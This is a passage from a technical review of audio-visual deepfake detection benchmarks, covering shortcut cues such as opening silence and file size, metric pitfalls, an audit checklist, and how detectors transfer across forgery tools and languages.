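MDS is designed to detect disagreement between sound and picture, but on AV-Deepfake1M it did little more than detect silence. RawNet2 also used the silence, but it had learned something about synthetic speech as well. AVAD's scores didn't change at all. That counts in its favour on FakeAVCeleb, but on AV-Deepfake1M its score was barely above chance to begin with and had little room to fall.

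A cleaner comparison is between AVH-Align and a supervised version that Smeu and colleagues trained on clips labelled real or fake. Both use the same AV-HuBERT embeddings and four-layer network.

| Detector | Training clips | FakeAVCeleb, original | FakeAVCeleb, trimmed | AV-Deepfake1M, original | AV-Deepfake1M, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin | Labelled, from FakeAVCeleb | 99.2% | 99.2% | 69.0% | 63.6% |
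| Twin | Labelled, from AV-Deepfake1M | 77.5% | 70.8% | 100.0% | 83.1% |
| AVH-Align | Real only | 94.6% | 94.6% | 85.9% | 83.5% |

In the frame-by-frame scores that Smeu and colleagues plotted, AVH-Align's twin model, trained on AV-Deepfake1M, always marks the first frame as fake. When it also detects the edited words, it scores them much lower than the opening silence. AVH-Align itself doesn't react to the first frame, and its scores rise during or just after the edit.

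The official AV-Deepfake1M test set has the same flaw. Its labels are secret and a contest server does the scoring, yet the twin got 99.9%, the silence classifier 98.4% and AVH-Align 85.2%. Anyone choosing a detector from that leaderboard would pick the twin, although it and AVH-Align perform equally well on trimmed validation clips.

A supervised detector can probably learn more from these fakes than the twin's 83.1% suggests. In the pseudo-fake study from the previous section, the same network reached 99.2% when trained on labelled AV-Deepfake1M clips that had been trimmed. If the two experiments are comparable, the fakes contain plenty of other evidence, and the twin learned little besides the silence because the silence was so easy to use.

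Testing on a second dataset doesn't guard against this either, because the silence is about the same length in both. Smeu and colleagues trained a version of the twin with a single linear layer on FakeAVCeleb. It scored 85.9% on AV-Deepfake1M but 66.6% after trimming, so the first score overstated how well it transfers from whole-clip fakes to word-level edits.

### Starting the training clips at random points

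Klemt and colleagues tried to stop a supervised detector from learning to use the silence. Their simple detector, SIMBA, has one encoder for sound, one for video and a classifier on top. They trained several versions on FakeAVCeleb, each time holding out one kind of manipulation for testing.

One version, trained to classify the type of manipulation, used 16 consecutive frames from the start of each clip. On cloned voices over real video, its AUC fell from almost 100% to 53.7% after the opening silence was trimmed. When trained on clips that began at random points, it scored 93.9% before trimming and 92.6% after. A clip that begins partway through a video seldom contains the opening silence, so the network has to learn from other evidence. Spreading the 16 frames over a longer stretch and starting at random points worked best, at 99.3% before trimming and 98.5% after.

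Random starts don't give a detector an ability it lacks. A version of SIMBA trained only to distinguish real from fake, again on consecutive frames, scored 74.3% on the cloned voices and 38.7% after trimming. With random starts, it scored 67.1% and 63.0%, which more accurately reflect how weak the detector is.

The problem also affects newer data. DeepSpeak v1 contains 13,000 videos of 220 people, with voices cloned by ElevenLabs, a commercial service. Most of its clips, real and fake, begin with some silence, but lip-sync fakes made with Wav2Lip and Video Retalking are over-represented among the clips with the shortest silences. When trained without random starts, SIMBA lost five points on the Wav2Lip fakes and eight on the Video Retalking fakes after trimming. Training with random starts removed most of that loss.

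### A network that has learned nothing

Trimming works only when the researcher already knows where the shortcut is. Boldisor and colleagues used a test that doesn't need this knowledge. They trained a linear classifier on labelled clips, using embeddings from an untrained AV-HuBERT with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about speech or faces, but it still gives different inputs different embeddings. If the classifier can use these embeddings to separate real clips from fake ones, the difference between real and fake is probably crude.

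| Trained on → tested on | Sound, untrained | Sound, trained | Picture, untrained | Picture, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Deepfake1M → FakeAVCeleb | 97.8% | 100% | 52.5% | 95.5% |
| FakeAVCeleb → AV-Deepfake1M | 92.0% | 99.0% | 49.3% | 64.1% |
| AV-Deepfake1M → AVLips | 51.9% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 90.5% |
| AV-Deepfake1M → Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 46.4% | 48.3% | 54.0% | 67.7% |

The 97.8% in the first row was measured on a dataset the classifier did not train on. It beats four of the five published detectors that Boldisor and colleagues ran on FakeAVCeleb, all except SpeechForensics. A silent frame gets an embedding unlike the others, and one such frame can largely determine a clip's score because that score is close to the maximum over its frames. Classification from the untrained network's picture embeddings is close to chance in all four rows, which suggests that these datasets have no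 equally crude shortcut in the lip region.

Embeddings from a random, untrained network could also carry vocoder noise, so the AUC alone doesn't prove that silence is the cause. But the untrained networks were much worse at locating edited frames than at classifying clips, so the classifier was mostly relying on something other than the edits. With the same random embeddings, the alignment network trained only on real clips scored about 50% on both AV-Deepfake1M and FakeAVCeleb.

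### General-purpose networks as a baseline

In June 2026, Pagon, Shen and colleagues audited three other benchmarks in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, using networks pretrained for purposes other than detecting fakes. They froze a general-purpose network for each medium, averaged its embeddings over each clip or image, and fitted linear classifiers to every layer. They then compared the best classifier with the published results of specialised detectors.

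| Benchmark | Frozen network | Best linear classifier | Best specialised detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGVDBench, fully generated video (AUC) | V-JEPA2 | 88.5% | 89.8% |
| Celeb-DF++, faces (AUC) | DINOv3 | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| ASVspoof2019, speech (equal error rate, lower is better) | XLS-R | 4.8% | 4.0% |

On AIGVDBench, the classifier was trained on fakes from one generator, Open-Sora, and tested on 31 generators. It beat eight of the ten specialised detectors listed. On Celeb-DF++, the other seven detectors scored between 67.5% and 72.3%, well below the linear classifier.

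Pagon and colleagues also asked why some generators are easier to detect than others. They measured how far each generator's output lies from the real training clips in the network's embeddings, and subtracted its distance from the nearest group of training fakes. The larger this difference, the easier the generator was to detect, with correlations of up to 0.74 for video, 0.63 for faces and 0.70 for speech. Some generators in a test set therefore produce output very similar to the fakes the classifier trained on, so a benchmark with 31 generators may contain far fewer than 31 new problems.

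Pagon and colleagues conclude that high scores on these benchmarks largely reflect a general understanding of video, images or sound, and that benchmark makers should routinely test a linear classifier on frozen embeddings. Their results support the recommendation better than the conclusion, because a general-purpose network might also represent real evidence of forgery, such as unnatural motion or a badly drawn mouth. A high score from such a network is therefore weaker evidence of a flawed benchmark than a high score from a random network. They also report results from the layer that scored best on the test set, which inflates the linear classifier's performance. None of the three benchmarks tests sound and picture together, so the audit provides no direct evidence about FakeAVCeleb or AV-Deepfake1M.

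### File size and a cleaner benchmark

File size, like silence, can help distinguish fake from real videos in AV-Deepfake1M and FakeAVCeleb. In *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026) divided each video's file size by its length. In the contest version of AV-Deepfake1M, fakes take up more space per second than real clips, and this ratio alone gives an AUC of 91.2%. On a FakeAVCeleb test of 70 real and 70 fake clips, it gives about 86%. A classifier trained on FakeAVCeleb using only size and length scored 86.5% on the contest data. On DFDC, file size was no better than guessing.

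Detectors normally receive decoded pictures and sound, not file sizes, so this doesn't show that any of them uses the cue. But different file sizes usually mean different compression, and saving a video twice can leave traces in the picture. Astrid and Foteinopoulou did not establish the cause or whether the traces survive decoding.

*MOZAIC* (Raza, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark designed to avoid such cues. Its makers gave every clip the same final encoding, normalised brightness, colour and loudness, and added an identical silence at the start. They also passed real voices through a vocoder and labelled the result as real, so that a detector can't succeed by treating all vocoder noise as fake. Linear classifiers using only file, frame and audio statistics then reached an AUC of at most 57%.

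When cleaning MOZAIC, Raza and colleagues also discarded pairs in which the fake failed checks such as lip synchronisation. This removed 13% of the candidates for one generator and 45% for another. The remaining fakes are better synchronised than the generators' usual output, so a synchronisation detector may do worse on MOZAIC than on unfiltered fakes.

### Average precision when most clips are fake

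AP can be misleading even on a test set without shortcuts, because guessing scores high when most of the clips are fake. Of the 577 Deepfake-Eval-2024 segments that Boldisor and colleagues prepared, 507 are fake, so guessing gives an AP of about 88%. On FakeAVCeleb, where they kept only fakes with both streams altered, guessing gives about 95%. The table compares AUC and AP for the same detectors.

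| Detector | Test set | AP from guessing | AUC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained AV-HuBERT, sound | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 88% | 53.4% | 89.2% |
| VideoMAE | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 88% | 39.3% | 84.3% |
| BRAVEn, picture | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 88% | 76.0% | 95.5% |
| Real-only alignment of Wav2Vec2 and CLIP | FakeAVCeleb | 95% | 21.7% | 90.7% |

The last detector ranks most real clips as more suspicious than most fakes, and its AP is still above 90%. The best result on Deepfake-Eval-2024, from BRAVEn, looks only six points better than the untrained network's in AP, but is nearly 23 points better in AUC. One way to make AP readable is to ask how much of the distance between guessing and perfection a detector covers:

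(AP − floor) / (1 − floor)

For BRAVEn this is (0.955 − 0.879)/(1 − 0.879), or 63%, and for the untrained network it is 11%.

AP was designed for the opposite case, where the thing to find is rare. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, gives a simulated example in which AUC is 0.95 but AP is only 0.32, because most alarms are false. A video platform's problem is closer to this, since *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) says the realistic share of deepfakes may be less than one in a million. At that rate, there would be far more false alarms for each fake found than in the earlier example with one fake in a thousand uploads. On a test set made mostly of fakes, the same detector would raise few false alarms.

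Using AUC instead of AP solves part of the problem. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that the area under the precision-recall curve, which AP estimates, isn't generally better than AUC for unbalanced data. They add that the precision-recall area can favour improvements in groups where positives are common, which in a deepfake test could mean a language or website with hardly any real clips. But AUC is noisy when one class is small. In the simulations of *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026), random predictions averaged an AUC of 50% at every class mix, but a single run at an extreme mix could reach about 75%.

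### Where real-only training is still exposed

A detector trained only on real footage can't learn from labels that silence means forgery, but it can still react to silence, or to any other production artifact, that is rare in real footage. Boldisor and colleagues' other real-only method, which predicts each frame's embedding from the frames before it, scored 64.4% on AV-Deepfake1M and 75.4% on FakeAVCeleb with random embeddings. It detected something unusual in the fakes without any information about speech, though it is unclear what.

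Synchronisation detectors are more exposed to timing errors. AVH-Align's high scores on some unedited stretches probably come from forgery software that rejoined sound and picture slightly out of step. On a benchmark, these offsets help the detector, since only the fakes went through that software. Online, an honest editor who cuts an interview and saves it again may cause the same offsets. Trimming doesn't remove them, because it cuts both streams by the same amount. Smeu and colleagues didn't measure how much of AVH-Align's 83.5% on trimmed AV-Deepfake1M clips comes from these offsets.

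The vocoded real voices in MOZAIC suggest a way to test whether a detector relies on traces of processing. A benchmark maker could separate the audio and video of real clips, rejoin them and save the file as a forger would, without changing any words or faces. If the detector scores these clips as more likely fake than untouched ones, part of its benchmark result comes from the processing.

### An audit checklist

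1. Compare real and fake clips, separately for each forgery type, on length, file size per second, resolution, frame rate, codec, sound encoding, volume and silence at both ends. Treat each property as a detector and calculate its AUC. A value far from 50% in either direction is a warning.
2. Trim both ends of every test clip by whole frames and score the detector again without retraining. If the score drops, retrain on trimmed clips or on clips that start at random points.
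3. Fit a linear classifier to the embeddings of an untrained network, and test it on a second dataset as well as the first.
4. Fit another to a frozen general-purpose network, choosing the layer on separate validation clips. Report a new detector's result as its margin over this baseline.
5. Where the edited frames are known, check that the detector's scores rise there and not at the first or last frame.
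6. Put real clips through the same processing and encoding as the fakes, and check that their scores don't rise.
7. Report AUC for each forgery type together with the number of real clips. If AP appears, print the share of fakes beside it.

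## Transfer across forgery types in benchmark tests

Reporting a separate AUC for each forgery type, the last item on that checklist, matters a great deal for detectors that learn only from real footage. The same synchronisation detector can catch nearly all of one tool's fakes and do no better than guessing on another's, and an overall average hides this difference.

### How the tests work

The tests below hold out one forgery type (a leave-one-out test) or evaluate detectors on another dataset or language. *MAVOS-DD* (Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues, 2025) holds out both generators and languages in a single benchmark of nearly 350 hours of video in eight languages. Existing detectors performed worse on the held-out clips.

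Many leave-one-out tests, including those of Anshul and colleagues, use five categories of FakeAVCeleb clips: cloned voice over real video, Wav2Lip mouths with real sound, Wav2Lip mouths with a cloned voice, and face swaps made with Faceswap or FSGAN (one category each), then processed with Wav2Lip and paired with a cloned voice. A detector trained only on real clips sees none of these categories in training, whereas a supervised detector tested on one category still trains on Wav2Lip mouths and cloned voices from the other four.

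The table gives the AUCs that Feng and colleagues measured this way. For each category, they retrained the supervised detectors on the other four. Their test set has 100 real clips and about 100 fakes per category, so an AUC near 94% has a margin of error of about three points either way, and one near 72% about seven.

| Detector | Trained on fakes | Cloned voice, real video | Wav2Lip, real sound | Wav2Lip, cloned voice | Faceswap and Wav2Lip, cloned voice | FSGAN and Wav2Lip, cloned voice | Average of last four |
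|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVAD | No | 71.6% | 93.7% | 94.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| AVBYOL | No | 50.0% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 80.8% | 33.8% | 59.2% |
| VQ-GAN | No | – | 49.3% | 56.9% | 53.0% | 48.0% | 51.8% |
| RealForensics | Yes | – | 93.0% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% | 97.1% |
| FTCN | Yes | – | 97.4% | 96.5% | 100% | 78.3% | 93.1% |
| LipForensics | Yes | – | 97.7% | 98.7% | 99.9% | 68.1% | 91.1% |
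| AD DFD | Yes | 73.3% | 97.4% | 100% | 99.7% | 55.4% | 88.1% |
| Xception | Yes | – | 88.3% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 68.5% | 85.3% |

A dash marks detectors that use only the picture and so cannot detect a cloned voice. LipForensics starts from a lip-reading network, FTCN uses only changes over time, AD DFD has one branch for sound and one for picture, and Xception is an ordinary image classifier.

Four of the five supervised detectors do much worse on the FSGAN clips than on any others. AD DFD falls from 99.7% on the Faceswap clips to 55.4% on the FSGAN clips, even though its training data included the Wav2Lip mouths and cloned voices that the FSGAN clips also contain. It must have relied on something that FSGAN clips lack, but nobody has identified what. AVAD's scores vary by only about two points across the four categories with altered video. RealForensics, which learned from real talking faces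 before training on fakes, is the one supervised detector whose score doesn't drop sharply on FSGAN clips, and its average is 2.6 points above AVAD's.

Training only on real footage does not guarantee transfer across forgery types. AVBYOL, which compares audio and visual embeddings learned without negatives, usually scored the FSGAN fakes as better matched than the real clips. VQ-GAN, which learns from real video what ordinary frames look like and flags improbable ones without using the sound, performed close to chance throughout.

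### Lip-sync

AVAD's 93.7% on Wav2Lip clips with real sound is its clearest lip-sync result, because only the mouth is fake. Feng and colleagues also tested the detectors on fakes made with LipGAN, a tool absent from all the training data. AVAD scored 94.1% and RealForensics 96.5%, while the other supervised detectors fell to between 65.5% and 85.2%. This is a fairer test of transfer to a new tool than the Wav2Lip columns above, although the same developers built both tools, so they are related.

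SpeechForensics, which compares AV-HuBERT embeddings over the whole clip, scored 100% on the Wav2Lip fakes when Liang and colleagues tested it. RealForensics scored 81.0% on the same fakes after training on FaceForensics++, which contains face swaps and expression transfers but no audio-driven lip-sync. The 93.0% for RealForensics in the table above therefore depended partly on training with other Wav2Lip clips.

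Fakes from newer tools are much harder to detect. In *BabelFake*, Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) recorded 496 consenting participants on their own webcams and made 379,582 fakes with 11 video tools and four voice cloners. Three of the video tools redraw the lips in an existing video. The next table gives AUCs for the two real-only detectors they tested, with cloned speech and with real speech.

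| Lip-sync tool | SpeechForensics, cloned speech | SpeechForensics, real speech | AVH-Align, cloned speech | AVH-Align, real speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeySync | 67.1% | 43.8% | 9.1% | 4.6% |
| MuseTalk | 84.9% | 69.9% | 29.2% | 6.5% |
| LatentSync | 82.3% | 49.3% | 12.6% | 6.6% |

With real speech, SpeechForensics is at or below chance on two of the three tools. Segna and colleagues found a similar drop in most of the detectors they tested, including some that use only the picture, and suggest that synthetic speech lowers the quality of the video the tools produce. People were also easier to fool when the speech was real. Raters judged 67% of the LatentSync clips with real speech genuine or probably genuine, compared with 27% of those with cloned speech, though the 67% figure comes from only 30 clips.

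AVH-Align did far worse than guessing, with an AUC of 18.5% over the whole test set, so it usually rated the fakes as better matched than the real recordings. One possible cause is that webcams often record sound slightly late. Unlike SpeechForensics, AVH-Align doesn't search for a constant lag, and a lip-sync tool that redraws the mouth to fit the sound would remove the lag. But this wouldn't explain why AVH-Align also scored below 10% on two of BabelFake's four face-swapping tools, HiFiFace and InSwapper, since a face swap should keep the original video's lag. The version of AVH-Align trained with labels, on AV-Deepfake1M, scored about 78% on those two tools and 50% on the other two, so the researchers may have processed the HiFiFace and InSwapper clips differently.

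### Cloned voices over real video

AVAD scored only 71.6% on untouched videos overlaid with a cloned voice, its lowest score in the five forgery categories that Feng and colleagues tested. This ought to be the easiest forgery for a synchronisation detector, since the new speech has its own timing. Training on LRS3 instead of LRS2 raised the score to 80.5% but slightly lowered the others.

The weakness is probably specific to AVAD rather than a problem with checking synchronisation in general. In the *SAVe* experiments described earlier, the alignment network from AVH-Align reached 99% on the same kind of clip after training on real clips from FakeAVCeleb, and 94% after training on other real footage. AVAD checks only whether the sequence of delays is unusual, and a clip whose audio and video never quite match may not produce an unusual enough sequence. Nobody has tested this explanation.

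The supervised AD DFD did no better, at 73.3%. If it had learned to use the opening silence in the clips with cloned voices, it should have done well here, so that shortcut evidently did not help it much.

### Do face swaps escape?

Feng and colleagues expect AVAD to miss forgeries that leave the mouth movements intact, which a face swap should do. Liang and colleagues, however, argue that forgers usually alter a video one frame at a time, which disturbs the lip motion. As evidence, they ran a lip-reading network on real and forged mouths. In their examples, the words it read from real lips were close to those in the audio, but its output for forged lips was often nonsense.

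The AVAD results above can't settle this. Both FakeAVCeleb categories with swapped faces also went through Wav2Lip and have a cloned voice, so a detector can flag them without detecting the swap. Liang and colleagues isolated the swaps by pairing FaceForensics++ videos with their original sound and by separating FakeAVCeleb's plain swaps from those that Wav2Lip had processed. The third column gives results for a version of SpeechForensics that uses only five frames at a time.

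| Fakes | AVAD | SpeechForensics, five frames | SpeechForensics | RealForensics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++, Deepfakes | 59.2% | 95.6% | 99.4% | 100% |
| FaceForensics++, FaceSwap | 55.1% | 74.9% | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| FakeAVCeleb, Faceswap | 52.8% | 69.3% | 93.9% | 98.1% |
| FakeAVCeleb, FSGAN | 53.9% | 85.4% | 96.0% | 100% |
| FakeAVCeleb, Faceswap and Wav2Lip | 95.8% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 94.7% |
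| FakeAVCeleb, FSGAN and Wav2Lip | 94.3% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

AVAD scores close to chance on plain face swaps, and about 40 points higher once Wav2Lip has processed the same kind of clip, so in its original tests it was detecting the lip-sync. Feng and colleagues were therefore right about their own detector, but Liang and colleagues were also right that these swaps damage the lips enough to show in a comparison with the sound. A swap can blur or distort the shape of the mouth without changing when it opens. AVAD models delays, so it has little to detect, but a comparison of speech content can pick up the damage. Even the five-frame version reaches 95.6% and 85.4% on two of the four sets of plain swaps, so the length of the window isn't the only difference.

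AVAD also does badly on the other two parts of FaceForensics++, Face2Face (59.9%) and NeuralTextures (58.4%), but the reason is less clear. These tools transfer another person's expressions, which might be expected to disturb timing more than a swap does. SpeechForensics scored 100% on both.

FaceSwap is the hardest of the four FaceForensics++ tools for SpeechForensics. Liang and colleagues suggest that it produces more accurate lip shapes because it uses the positions of features on the target's face, such as the corners of the mouth, to generate the new one. If so, the evidence will weaken as swapping tools get better at copying the mouth. The results on BabelFake point that way:

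| Face-swapping tool | Year | SpeechForensics | AVH-Align | Linear classifier on BRAVEn's picture embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiFiFace | 2021 | 63.6% | 9.9% | 69.8% |
| InSwapper | 2024 | 71.0% | 9.3% | 74.7% |
| Deep-Live-Cam | 2025 | 72.7% | 39.4% | 76.6% |
| CanonSwap | 2025 | 80.2% | 36.0% | 79.9% |

SpeechForensics averages 72% here, compared with 91% to 99% on the older swaps. The tool's age doesn't explain the differences within the table, since the oldest tool is the hardest to detect and one of the newest is the easiest. The webcam footage may also be harder than the television and celebrity clips in the older sets, which would lower the scores for every tool. The linear classifier in the last column, trained on labelled fakes from MAVOS-DD, averages only a few points higher, so newer swaps are difficult for supervised detectors of this kind too.

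Swap detectors that look for a blending seam do poorly on compressed or noisy video. Face X-ray, one such supervised detector, scored 97.7% on clean FaceForensics++ clips but averaged only 52.8%, close to guessing, when Liang and colleagues compressed the videos at five strengths. SpeechForensics fell only from 97.6% to 94.2%, and RealForensics from 99.6% to 97.2%. Random noise lowered SpeechForensics to 80.8%, RealForensics to 75.6% and Face X-ray to 51.7%. So for an old swap in a badly compressed clip, comparing the lips with the speech is more reliable than searching for a seam, but for a recent swap neither is certain to work. If genuine recordings of the person's voice are available, the clip can also be compared with those, as in POI-Forensics.

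### Short edits

Fake clips in AV-Deepfake1M have only a word or two changed. Smeu and colleagues used 10,000 clips from the dataset to test three detectors trained only on real footage. AVAD scored 54.3%, SpeechForensics 68.8% and their own AVH-Align 85.9%.

These forgeries are hard to detect mostly because so little of the clip is fake. Suppose a forger replaces eight frames of a ten-second, 250-frame clip, and the similarity between sound and picture drops from 0.7 to 0.2 in those frames. The clip's average similarity then drops by only 8/250 × 0.5 = 0.016, far less than the normal variation between genuine clips. SpeechForensics averages over the clip and AVAD adds up its errors, so this variation hides the edit in both scores. AVH-Align's rule is close to a maximum, so a few mismatched frames can still change its score noticeably.

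The results given earlier allow a rough estimate of how much pooling and the trained comparison network each contribute. Direct comparison of AV-HuBERT embeddings rose from about 68% to 80.0% when scored on the worst frames, and AVH-Align fell to 76.8% with plain averaging. Worst-frame pooling therefore adds about 9 to 12 points and the trained network about 6 to 8, though familiar training footage may inflate the network's figure.

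The edits are also hard to see because TalkLip redraws the lips to fit the new word, so the sound and picture roughly agree even inside the edited stretch. Supervised detectors that use only the picture did poorly on the official test set. The best one listed by Smeu and colleagues, Xception trained on frame labels, scored 68.7%, compared with 85.2% for AVH-Align.

Picture-based detectors generally transfer poorly from whole-clip fakes to short edits. In tests by Boldisor and colleagues on AV-Deepfake1M, RealForensics scored 60.7%, and their linear classifier on BRAVEn's picture embeddings, trained on FakeAVCeleb, scored 66.3%.

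### Korean and other languages

KoDF is the usual benchmark for testing detectors on a new language, but published scores on it come from different mixes of forgery types. Feng and colleagues used 100 real clips and 100 fakes, all with faces driven by an audio recording, and later researchers copied this set-up. Liang and colleagues used 1,000 fakes from each of four groups, three of which are face swaps or motion transfers.

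| Detector | Trained on fakes | KoDF, audio-driven fakes only | KoDF, four groups of fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVAD | No | 86.9% | 58.0% |
| SpeechForensics | No | – | 91.7% |
| AVH-Align | No | 90.1% | – |
| RealForensics | Yes | 93.6% | 84.3% |
| LipForensics | Yes | 86.6% | 59.6% |
| AVFF | Yes | 95.5% | – |
| HAVIC | Yes | 98.9% | – |

The supervised detectors in the first column of scores were trained on FakeAVCeleb, which, like KoDF, contains Wav2Lip fakes. Those in the second column were trained on FaceForensics++, which does not.

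AVAD fell from 86.9% to 58.0% because of the forgery types in the larger test, not because the speech was Korean. If it scored 86.9% on the audio-driven quarter of that test, it must have averaged about 48% on the other three quarters, as expected from its results on plain face swaps. SpeechForensics, trained mostly on English, still reached 91.7%.

The best performer is HAVIC, from *Leave No Stone Unturned* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It first trains on real LRS2 clips, learning to rebuild hidden parts of each stream, match short segments of sound and picture, and predict a summary of one stream from the other. The matching loss treats nearby segments of the same clip as weaker negatives than distant ones, which should reduce the penalty for failing to separate similar moments. HAVIC then trains on labelled fakes from FakeAVCeleb. Without the training on real footage, its AUC on KoDF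 fell from 98.9% to 71.0%, a drop similar to the one in the shift-prediction experiments described earlier. Removing only the contrastive matching loss lowered the AUC to 94.4%.

A test of how language affects detection should keep the forgeries and recording conditions the same. Liang and colleagues sorted the FaceForensics++ clips by spoken language and found that SpeechForensics scored between 97.2% and 100% in every group, including 97.8% in English, 98.3% in Arabic and 100% in Russian. However, SpeechForensics detects the forgeries in that set easily, which left little room for a difference between languages to appear.

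BabelFake is a better test, because Segna and colleagues recorded about 100 people in each of five languages with the same protocol and ran the same forgery tools on all of them. SpeechForensics scored 83.8% in Spanish, 81.0% in English, 78.9% in German, 77.7% in French and 77.5% in Italian. No language was hardest for every detector. The 6.3-point gap between Spanish and Italian was about as large as the gap between white participants (81.1%) and others (74.7%), and both were far smaller than the differences between forgery tools. All five languages are Germanic or Romance, so BabelFake provides no evidence about languages such as Mandarin or Hindi, and KoDF remains the main evidence on a more distant language.

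### Retests with one set of clips

Boldisor and colleagues ran many detectors on the same clips, whereas most comparisons in this field place a new detector's results beside figures from other people's papers. They also tested the linear classifiers described earlier, which they trained for this comparison on about 23,000 labelled clips from AV-Deepfake1M. Where the labels allowed, they again kept only fakes with both sound and picture altered.

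| Detector | Training clips | FakeAVCeleb | AV-Deepfake1M | AVLips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, BRAVEn picture embeddings | AV-Deepfake1M, labelled | 98.8% | 93.0% | 96.7% |
| Linear classifier, AV-HuBERT, both streams together | AV-Deepfake1M, labelled | 99.5% | 99.9% | 84.4% |
| Linear classifier, Wav2Vec2 sound embeddings | AV-Deepfake1M, labelled | 99.9% | 100% | 56.3% |
| AVFF, unofficial version | AV-Deepfake1M, labelled | 89.2% | 98.0% | 53.9% |
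| AuViRe | AV-Deepfake1M, labelled, in full | 88.1% | 100% | 72.4% |
| RealForensics | FaceForensics++, labelled | 89.1% | 60.7% | 76.8% |
| AVAD | Real only | 95.2% | 52.9% | 73.2% |
| SpeechForensics | Real only | 100% | 68.1% | 92.7% |

AuViRe is a supervised detector designed to locate the forged segments of a video, and it learns to reconstruct AV-HuBERT embeddings along the way.

A single linear layer on BRAVEn's picture embeddings beats every published detector compared here on AVLips, and all but SpeechForensics on FakeAVCeleb. The embeddings matter more than the classifier, since performance mostly stayed about the same or fell slightly when Boldisor and colleagues replaced the linear layer with a four-layer transformer. BRAVEn was trained on real talking faces, and its picture network was then trained on lip reading. Only the linear layer was trained on fakes, which may be why the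 detector transfers so well from short edits to whole-clip lip-sync.

The audio-based classifiers appear perfect on the first two datasets, where an opening silence identifies the fakes, but fail on AVLips, where much of the audio is real. BRAVEn's visual embeddings can't use the silence directly, so their scores are more credible. However, BRAVEn was trained on VoxCeleb2 and LRS3, which also supplied real clips for these test sets, so familiar footage may have raised its scores.

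The AUC of 53.9% on AVLips comes from the unofficial version of AVFF, and the original might do much better. The unofficial version started from a network trained on Kinetics, a dataset of human actions, while Oorloff and colleagues trained theirs on LRS3, a dataset of people talking.

The ranking also changes on newer fakes. On BabelFake, a linear classifier on BRAVEn's visual embeddings scored 70.3% or 72.6%, depending on its training set, while SpeechForensics, which was trained without fakes, scored 79.8%. Adding BRAVEn's audio embeddings raised the classifier's score by only a point or two.

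### One detector, several scores

AVAD has at least five published AUCs on FakeAVCeleb, all from the same method and mostly close to the same code.

| Who measured it | Which fakes count | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Smeu and colleagues; Boldisor and colleagues | Both streams altered | 95.2% |
| Feng and colleagues | Average of the four categories with Wav2Lip mouths | 94.5% |
| Feng and colleagues | Average of those four and cloned voices over real video | 90.0% |
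| Liang and colleagues | All altered pictures, including plain face swaps | 85.0% |
| Smeu and colleagues | All fakes in the dataset | 84.5% |

Nearly all of the spread in scores comes from which fakes are counted. Every score above 90% excludes plain face swaps and cloned voices over real video, on which AVAD is weak. Feng and colleagues also weight each category equally, while the last two rows pool all the clips, which gives common types more weight.

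The training set also affects how well supervised detectors score. RealForensics scored 97.1% on FakeAVCeleb after training on the other categories in that dataset and 90.2% after training on FaceForensics++. AVFF scored 99.1% on held-out clips from its own training dataset, and an unofficial version of it scored 89.2% when the training fakes came from AV-Deepfake1M.

The definition of a fake can differ within a single table. Oorloff and colleagues counted a clip as fake for audio-visual detectors if either the sound or the picture was altered, but for picture-only detectors only if the picture was altered. This is fair to the picture-only detectors, but it means that the two groups were tested on different tasks.

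Small changes in code account for the rest. Sound and picture embeddings sometimes differ in length by a few frames. Boldisor and colleagues cut the end off the longer one when they reimplemented SpeechForensics, while the original samples it evenly, which they say works slightly better. In Peng and colleagues' comparison on KoDF, the figures for AVAD, RealForensics and three other detectors are identical to those Feng and colleagues reported three years earlier, so they were probably copied rather than measured again.

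### Forgery type against method

The last table gives AUCs by forgery type for three detectors trained only on real footage and for RealForensics, which was trained on real footage and then on labelled fakes from FaceForensics++. Where a cell has two figures, they are in the same order as the tools in the first column, and a range covers several tools. The FakeAVCeleb figures for AVH-Align are for its alignment network after *SAVe* retrained it on real footage from another source.

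| Forgery type and test set | AVAD | SpeechForensics | AVH-Align | RealForensics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap, original sound: Faceswap, FSGAN (FakeAVCeleb) | 52.8%, 53.9% | 93.9%, 96.0% | 69%, 72% | 98.1%, 100% |
| Face swap, original sound: four tools (BabelFake) | – | 63.6–80.2% | 9.3–39.4% | – |
| Face swap and lip-sync: Faceswap, FSGAN (FakeAVCeleb) | 95.8%, 94.3% | 99.9%, 99.9% | 88%, 87% | 94.7%, 99.2% |
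| Lip-sync: Wav2Lip (FakeAVCeleb) | 93.9% | 100% | 89% | 81.0% |
| Lip-sync to cloned speech: three tools (BabelFake) | – | 67.1–84.9% | 9.1–29.2% | – |
| Lip-sync to real speech: three tools (BabelFake) | – | 43.8–69.9% | 4.6–6.6% | – |
| Cloned voice over real video (FakeAVCeleb) | 71.6–80.5% | – | 94% | Cannot detect |
| Word-level edits (AV-Deepfake1M) | 54.3% | 68.8% | 85.9% | 60.7% |
| Talking head from one photograph: four tools (BabelFake) | – | 69.7–97.0% | 4.8–35.6% | – |

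## Performance on new generators and on fakes circulating online

AVH-Align scored the sound and picture as better matched in fakes from several of BabelFake's newer tools than in the genuine recordings. Such results are more likely now that developers train lip-sync tools on synchronisation scores and some new models generate the sound and picture together.

### Generators trained on a synchronisation score

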